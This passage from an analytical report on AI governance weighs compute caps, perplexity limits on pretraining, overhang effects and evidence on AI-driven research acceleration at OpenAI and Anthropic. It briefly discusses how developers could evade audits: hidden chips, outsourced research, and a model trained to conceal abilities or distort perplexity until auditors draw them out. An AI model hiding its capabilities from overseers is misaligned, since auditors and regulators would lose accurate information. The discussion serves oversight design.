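A cap works only if outsiders can tell how a company uses its chips. Larsen and Dean propose that companies log every job with its chip-hours and purpose, then sort the jobs into capabilities research and other uses. The companies would publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them. Research that helps both safety and capabilities would count as capabilities research.

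Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every other limit needs similar checks. A company could evade a waiting period, for instance, by running a new model on chips the auditor doesn't know about. It could also sell an outside firm access to the model, let that firm do the research, and then take back the results.

On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that determined cheating would defeat the basic method, but argue that further measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of total compute, a company that reported using 15%, the most the cap allows, might really be using 21%, or 1.4 times the cap.

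A bill introduced in California on 8 December 2026, SB 27, would combine a cap with a waiting period from April 2027, but it leaves the percentage and the number of days blank. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support the bill but worry about its exemption for models trained on less than 10²⁵ FLOP. They think better algorithms probably already let a new model below that threshold outperform the older, larger models that a wait of several months would allow.

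That would require very fast progress. Grok 4 used about 50 times the exempt amount of compute. With tenfold annual efficiency gains, an exempt model would take 20 months to catch up with it. Even with 60-fold gains, the top of Aaron Scher's range for catch-up progress, it would take more than 11 months. The exemption would still become a larger loophole every year. Independent verification of the companies' compute reports would also not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap.

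### Limiting pretraining by perplexity

Pachocki proposed another kind of limit in November 2026. Developers would agree on a capability level, measured by perplexity and other metrics, and not exceed it until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, quotes the proposal and objects that companies split text into tokens differently. Anthropic uses more tokens per word, so its models have lower perplexity per token and would look closer to a shared limit than they are. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fix this fairly easily by testing all models on a common dataset.

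Larsen and colleagues take deliberate manipulation more seriously. A model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but a company might also switch to a training objective other than predicting the next token, which may make it unclear whether the company is cheating. They suggest that auditors inspect the training methods and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities the company has hidden.

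Even an honest company could keep improving its models through post-training. Ivanov concludes from data on open-weight models that a perplexity cap could at most halve the speed of progress. The true reduction might be smaller, because companies would move researchers and compute from pretraining to post-training. It could also be larger if post-training gains run out without better base models, which the existing evidence can't rule out.

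Larsen and colleagues support the proposal but prefer other limits. They would like it much more if it also restricted progress in pretraining algorithms. Otherwise companies would keep discovering better algorithms without using them to lower perplexity, and could use them all at once when the limit ended. Competitors might also steal them in the meantime.

### What happens when a limit ends

Such a build-up is often called an overhang. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, it leads to a rebound only if the limit ends suddenly and progress can catch up with where it would have been.

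Suppose a limit lasts one year, during which effective compute would normally have grown 13.5-fold. The time lost for good is the logarithm of whatever is still missing when the limit ends, divided by the logarithm of 13.5. If chips accumulated but algorithms stood still, a factor of three is missing, and

$$\frac{\ln 3}{\ln 13.5} = 0.42 \text{ years}, \text{ or about 5 months}.$$

| During the year | Missing when the limit ends | Lasting delay |
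|---|---|---|
| No new pretraining runs, but algorithms and chips improve as usual | nothing | none |
| Capabilities research cut 4.4-fold, then fully restored | 1.7- to 2.3-fold | 2.5 to 4 months |
| Algorithmic progress stops, but chips accumulate | 3-fold | 5 months |
| Algorithms and chips both stop | 13.5-fold | 12 months |

The second row assumes algorithmic progress ran at anywhere from half to less than a quarter of its normal speed. Every row leaves out post-training and the time a new training run takes, and assumes the company returns to its old growth rate afterwards. In the first row, the company could make up the whole year with a single large run.

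When a reallocation of compute ends, research compute rebounds because the chips still exist. A company that had been renting them to customers could return them to research within days, raising research compute 4.4-fold. Some of the discoveries missed during the reallocation would still take time to make. After a waiting period ends, the company could immediately give its researchers models it had already trained.

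A limit can still be useful even if progress rebounds completely afterwards. Larsen and colleagues argue that an overhang makes a limit harmful only if the faster progress afterwards does more damage than the extra time was worth. A year without stronger models gives people a year to improve security or study the models they have. But if the dangerous stage comes later, an early pause may not add time when it is most needed. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* instead recommends caps that rise gradually, at a speed that regulators can adjust as they learn more. That would also spread out any rebound.

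### How much the estimates depend on the model

The AI Futures Model leaves out several things that could change the ranking of these policies. It assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. It doesn't account for companies switching to research that needs less compute, which they would have a strong reason to do under a cap, so the estimate of a year may be too high. It also omits the automation of chip design and production, which matters more for a long slowdown because chips would have more time to improve.

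A different assumption about what drives research would change the results more. The model by Whitfill and colleagues leaves out research labour. In that model, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of AI's time horizon, but a waiting period has no effect because it reduces only the quality of AI labour.

Tadepalli's evidence lies between the two. METR had attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli argues that when a company's researchers become more productive, the company has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli estimates that AI's own share is below half once that compute is counted separately. If this is right, limiting research compute would slow progress more than an estimate based on AI labour alone suggests, and delaying the use of new models would slow it less.

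## Checking projections against what has happened

If AI research effort has grown 25-fold a year since MacAskill and Moorhouse published their projection in March 2025, it is now about 280 times as large. If it has grown 75-fold a year, it is about 1,900 times as large. Nobody has published a measurement of research effort that could be used to distinguish these rates. The available data cover how well base models predict text, how finished models score on tests, and how much a few companies use AI in their own research, so each kind of data can be used to check only part of the calculation.

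### Pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI released the log-perplexity of 13 base models, going back to GPT-3.5, on the same held-out sample of its own code. Pachocki wrote that the numbers give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but that shared safety measures were more urgent.

Raschka explains that to compute the loss, the tester gives the model some text, looks up the probability it assigned to each token that actually comes next, takes the negative natural logarithm, and averages over all the tokens. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 means it typically gave the right token a probability of about 40%.

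Cotra and Denain at METR fitted two connected straight lines to the data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on the fitting method, and METR now gives a range of roughly four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). On the fitted lines, more than half of the fall since 2022 came after February 2026.

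gw (2026) gives the most ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*, a page of short posts on LessWrong. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then said that Spud, the code name for a model from around March 2026, was two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw thinks OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human research, and trained a few larger models in quick succession on chips it already had. gw calls this the hypothesis to beat and faults METR for leaving it out. If gw is right, much of the recent fall was catching up, and the average since 2022, roughly 0.05 a year, is a better guide to the future than 0.156.

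The measurement also has problems. OpenAI admits that the held-out sample is small, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart doesn't correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Newer models may train on more code, which would make them look better than they are when tested on code, though Ivanov's results for open-weight models suggest that this has little effect.

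Anthropic published its own loss curve in December. METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the speedup is less clear, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept declining while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different data, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

To compare any of this with the projection, one has to convert loss into effective compute. Inverting the scaling curve $L = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$ gives

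$$\frac{C_2}{C_1} = \left(\frac{L_1 - E}{L_2 - E}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

where $E$ is the part of the loss that no training removes. The data OpenAI released are a list of losses and dates, without $E$ or $\alpha$. The table starts from a loss of 0.90 and borrows an $\alpha$ of 0.093, which Gundlach and colleagues measured on small transformers and different text. The values of $E$ are invented.

| Loss that no training removes | Growth of effective compute a year, before February 2026 | After February 2026 |
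|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3-fold | 7.7-fold |
| 0.4 | 1.6-fold | 56-fold |
| 0.6 | 2.3-fold | 2,700-fold |

The projection's 13.5-fold growth is far above every figure in the middle column. That makes sense for a company that wasn't scaling up its base models, but one of the leading developers still fell well short of the trend for about three years. In the last column, 13.5 corresponds to an $E$ of about 0.17, and nobody outside OpenAI can say whether that is right. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. Together with the scaling curve, that would show how much of the fall came from better algorithms and how much from more chips.

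Even a perfect conversion would check only the pretraining factors. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. The test also gives the model no chance to reason before it predicts a token, so it doesn't measure what a model gains by writing out thousands of tokens of working. GPT-4o and o3 could therefore have almost the same loss and be 22 points apart in capability.

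### Benchmark scores

Measures of finished models include post-training. The Epoch Capabilities Index estimates how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is at the same time, using the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It predicts a model's score on a benchmark as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a\,(c - d)}}$$

where $c$ is the model's capability, $d$ the benchmark's difficulty and $a$ how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Because $c$ has no natural unit, a slope in points per year says nothing about research effort until somebody supplies an exchange rate.

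When reasoning models arrived in 2024, the yearly rise in the best scores roughly doubled, to about 15 points. In its analysis of the acceleration, Epoch AI cautions that within the same few months, companies used more inference compute, did more RL, and had models write out their reasoning. The index therefore can't show how much each change contributed.

One of the four measures in that analysis, based on the coding benchmark WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. The benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL hasn't focused on tasks with such tight limits. This matters for projections of research because a large post-training gain on the tasks companies train for may not carry over to other tasks.

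The index seems to have stayed on its post-2024 trend. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, and an OpenAI model released on 3 September 2026 leads Epoch AI's model listing with 166. That is a gain of about 15 points a year, although the uncertainty in the older score alone means the rate could be anywhere from 10 to 18.

The index shows no second break in early 2026, which is odd because OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster then. Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models gives a rough estimate of the gain to expect. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and it scored 10 points higher. At that rate, the fall in loss between February and September 2026, about 0.09 on METR's line, should have added some 32 points. OpenAI's best model in September scored only 14 points more than GPT-5.2 had in December, and those 14 points include the gains from nine months of post-training.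 A rate taken from one pair of models could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but the shortfall is still hard to explain fully.

Three METR researchers proposed an explanation on 5 December, summarised by Techkoll. Models differ in how effectively they use additional output tokens, and improving that skill can raise benchmark scores while the base model hardly changes. The share of improvement that comes from this skill rather than from the base model has varied over time across OpenAI's models. The index lets models use output tokens flexibly, so it can rise steadily while the source of the improvement shifts. METR offers this only as a possibility and published it as a research note, which gets less review than its reports.

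If the explanation is right, the index can stay steady even when both of the gains that the projection multiplies change a lot. The index also can't be used to estimate the gain in research per unit of inference compute, because a model can raise its score by giving longer answers. If pretraining sped up in 2026 while total progress did not, then one of three things must be true, and the public data don't show which: post-training contributed less, the two gains overlapped, or a point on the index now represents more effective compute than before.

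### Time horizons

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, has a more natural unit, human working time.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | about 3.5 months | about 10-fold |

The first two doubling times come from METR, and Tadepalli's model uses the second. The third comes from *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's update. The commentator adds that METR had suspected a faster trend from the start but had only six data points to support it.

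The doubling time changes little when people redo the analysis. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task, including tasks that no human tester completed. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves are much less certain. Counting failed human attempts makes them 28% to 47% longer, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between testers would multiply or divide them by 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR used stronger testers for harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check.

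Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between task lengths of 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through the easier range mostly in 2023 and 2024, so part of the faster growth since 2023 may come from measuring progress by task length. This can't explain all of it, because growth stayed fast once models had moved on to longer tasks.

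Time horizons can calibrate the projection but can't confirm it, because the same horizon growth is consistent with different rates of effective compute growth. If effective compute, including post-training gains, grows 40.5-fold a year and the horizon grows 6.9-fold, each doubling of the horizon takes 3.8 times as much effective compute. If effective compute actually grew 400-fold a year, the same horizon growth would mean that each doubling takes 8.6 times as much. Testing the projection against horizons would require an independent estimate of how much effective compute a doubling takes.

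The scale is also becoming harder to use. METR's latest capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in the rest of its title that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The METR Capability Index also shows no break in early 2026.

### Why Anthropic sped up

The best evidence that AI is already changing the pace of AI research comes from one company, Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, staff and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main numbers.

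| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, Anthropic's version of the index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the same data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR suggests two possible reasons why the figure for all developers is lower. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the index underrates Anthropic's models.

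METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration is a guess. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, though they think other factors mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

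In a November 2026 post on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist offered a different interpretation. The post argued that the index's slope doubled in 2024 because of an acceleration at OpenAI, which then set the pace for the industry. Anthropic's slope didn't double until late 2025. On this reading, each company sped up once, by about the same factor, and the frontier is not moving four times as fast as before 2024. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because they weren't good enough at the time. nostalgebraist questions whether Anthropic's had a different cause, since it could be the gain from large-scale reasoning training arriving a year later.

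Anthropic's slope changed well after February 2025, when the company released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. nostalgebraist's explanation therefore holds only if the big gain came from scaling up RL, some time after Anthropic had introduced it. That is quite possible, since OpenAI started with very little RL compute and increased it quickly afterwards.

A third possibility is that Anthropic began training bigger models. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's chart and found that the data also fit a one-time jump with Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a larger class of models, followed by a slope about 1.6 times as steep as before. METR had argued against a jump alone, but a jump combined with a smaller acceleration is harder to exclude. METR's confidence about training compute may not exclude it either, if METR meant how fast compute was growing rather than how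 Anthropic divided it among models. dprkay guesses that progress is now about twice as fast, but was closer to 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026. Hiring may also have helped, since two of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned it as a major factor.

These explanations imply different trends for 2027. If the cause was a late gain from reasoning training, progress should follow a straight line at the new slope, then a shallower one when RL can no longer take a larger share of training compute. dprkay thinks that share may already be too high to double again. If bigger models were the cause, the next jump has to wait for the next increase in size. If AI is causing the acceleration, the slope should keep getting steeper, because each generation of models helps more with building the next. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent this over the next year.

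Pretraining loss already offers some evidence. Reasoning training leaves loss almost unchanged, so if Anthropic's loss fell faster in 2026, something else lowered it. That could be AI assistance or larger models, and the loss curve can't distinguish between them. Nostalgebraist's account fits the public data about as well as METR's. METR has seen much more evidence, so its estimate deserves weight, but outsiders can't check the 80% figure.

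### From faster progress to more research labour

Anthropic has its own reason to measure this, because its safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. In the public version of its August report, the company said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic called it plausible in the private version that the true figure exceeded two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

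A doubling in the speed of progress implies more than a doubling of research labour, because labour is only one of the inputs. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the speedup to the increase in labour. The projection's own factors can illustrate her first two steps.

1. In logarithms, physical training compute grows 1.50 a year, and software, counting algorithms and post-training at threefold each, grows 2.20. The total is 3.70. To double it to 7.40 without faster growth in compute, software has to grow 5.90, or 2.7 times as fast. Cotra's figure is 2.5 to 3.
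2. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that, or about sevenfold. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra gives a range of four to nine.
3. Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, so the increase in labour has to keep growing just to maintain the pace. Cotra therefore puts today's figure at perhaps tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report an increase of about twelvefold, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the projection. Both figures could be too high. If progress is 1.4 times as fast instead of twice as fast, as in METR's estimate for all developers, the first two steps give 2.8-fold instead of sevenfold. If Tadepalli is right that AI's own share of the acceleration is below half, the increase is smaller still. People are also poor judges of how long their work would have taken without help.

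Even a reliable tenfold figure would give only the current level of AI's contribution, while the projection is about how fast that contribution grows. Suppose each researcher at Anthropic now does the work of ten, so AI adds nine units of labour for every human one. Calculating the yearly growth also requires knowing AI's contribution a year ago, which nobody measured in the same way.

| Researcher's output a year ago, relative to working without AI | AI's contribution then | Growth to nine units today |
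|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 0.1 | 90-fold |
| 1.4 times | 0.4 | 22-fold |
| 2 times | 1 | 9-fold |

All three starting points are believable for late 2025. The first would support a rate above 75-fold, the second a rate near 25-fold, and the third a rate close to the central estimate for copies of fixed ability. Staff growth would raise all three rates.

Cotra also explains that the tenfold gain means one researcher living through ten days for every day that passes in the outside world, and warns against picturing it as a team of ten, which would be worth much less. The projection measures research effort in equivalent researchers, so converting a speed-up into effort requires a further assumption about how well researchers work in parallel.

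### What companies count inside

Companies have better records of how much their researchers use AI. Anthropic has reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. At OpenAI, agents began working more hours than humans in the summer of 2026. dprkay reads OpenAI's chart of token use as showing that users at the 90th percentile were spending $7,500 a day by mid-August, about twice as much as five weeks earlier.

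That pace can't last long. Even if the tokens cost OpenAI a tenth of the listed price, three more doublings would bring the cost to $6,000 per researcher per day. The spending also measures input rather than research output. A researcher who runs twenty agents on the same problem and keeps one result uses twenty times the tokens without getting twenty times the research, and code that an agent writes because it has become easy to produce may add little.

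Anthropic also has a catalogue of 378 task categories for tracking AI's part in its work. The list could be a good measure of breadth, and it is the closest thing to the full list of research tasks that Tadepalli's model requires. But counting categories gives equal weight to one that takes minutes of a researcher's week and one that takes days. Measuring research effort would require the human hours each category used to take, the share of that work AI now does, and some allowance for quality. A high overall percentage could also hide the few categories that hold back the rest.

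All of these records come from one or two companies, but the projection covers AI research effort worldwide, in every field of science and technology. In the formula $E = s \times C \times q$, the best public data are on $C$, the world's inference compute. The records of agent use give some evidence about $s$, the share that goes to research, at OpenAI and Anthropic, where it is probably highest. Prices and benchmark scores give indirect evidence about $q$, the research that a unit of compute yields, but there is no direct measurement of it. A company could start measuring $q$ by randomly assigning some projects to be done without AI, having the results valued by people who don't know which projects used it, recording the compute used, and repeating the exercise with comparable projects a year later.
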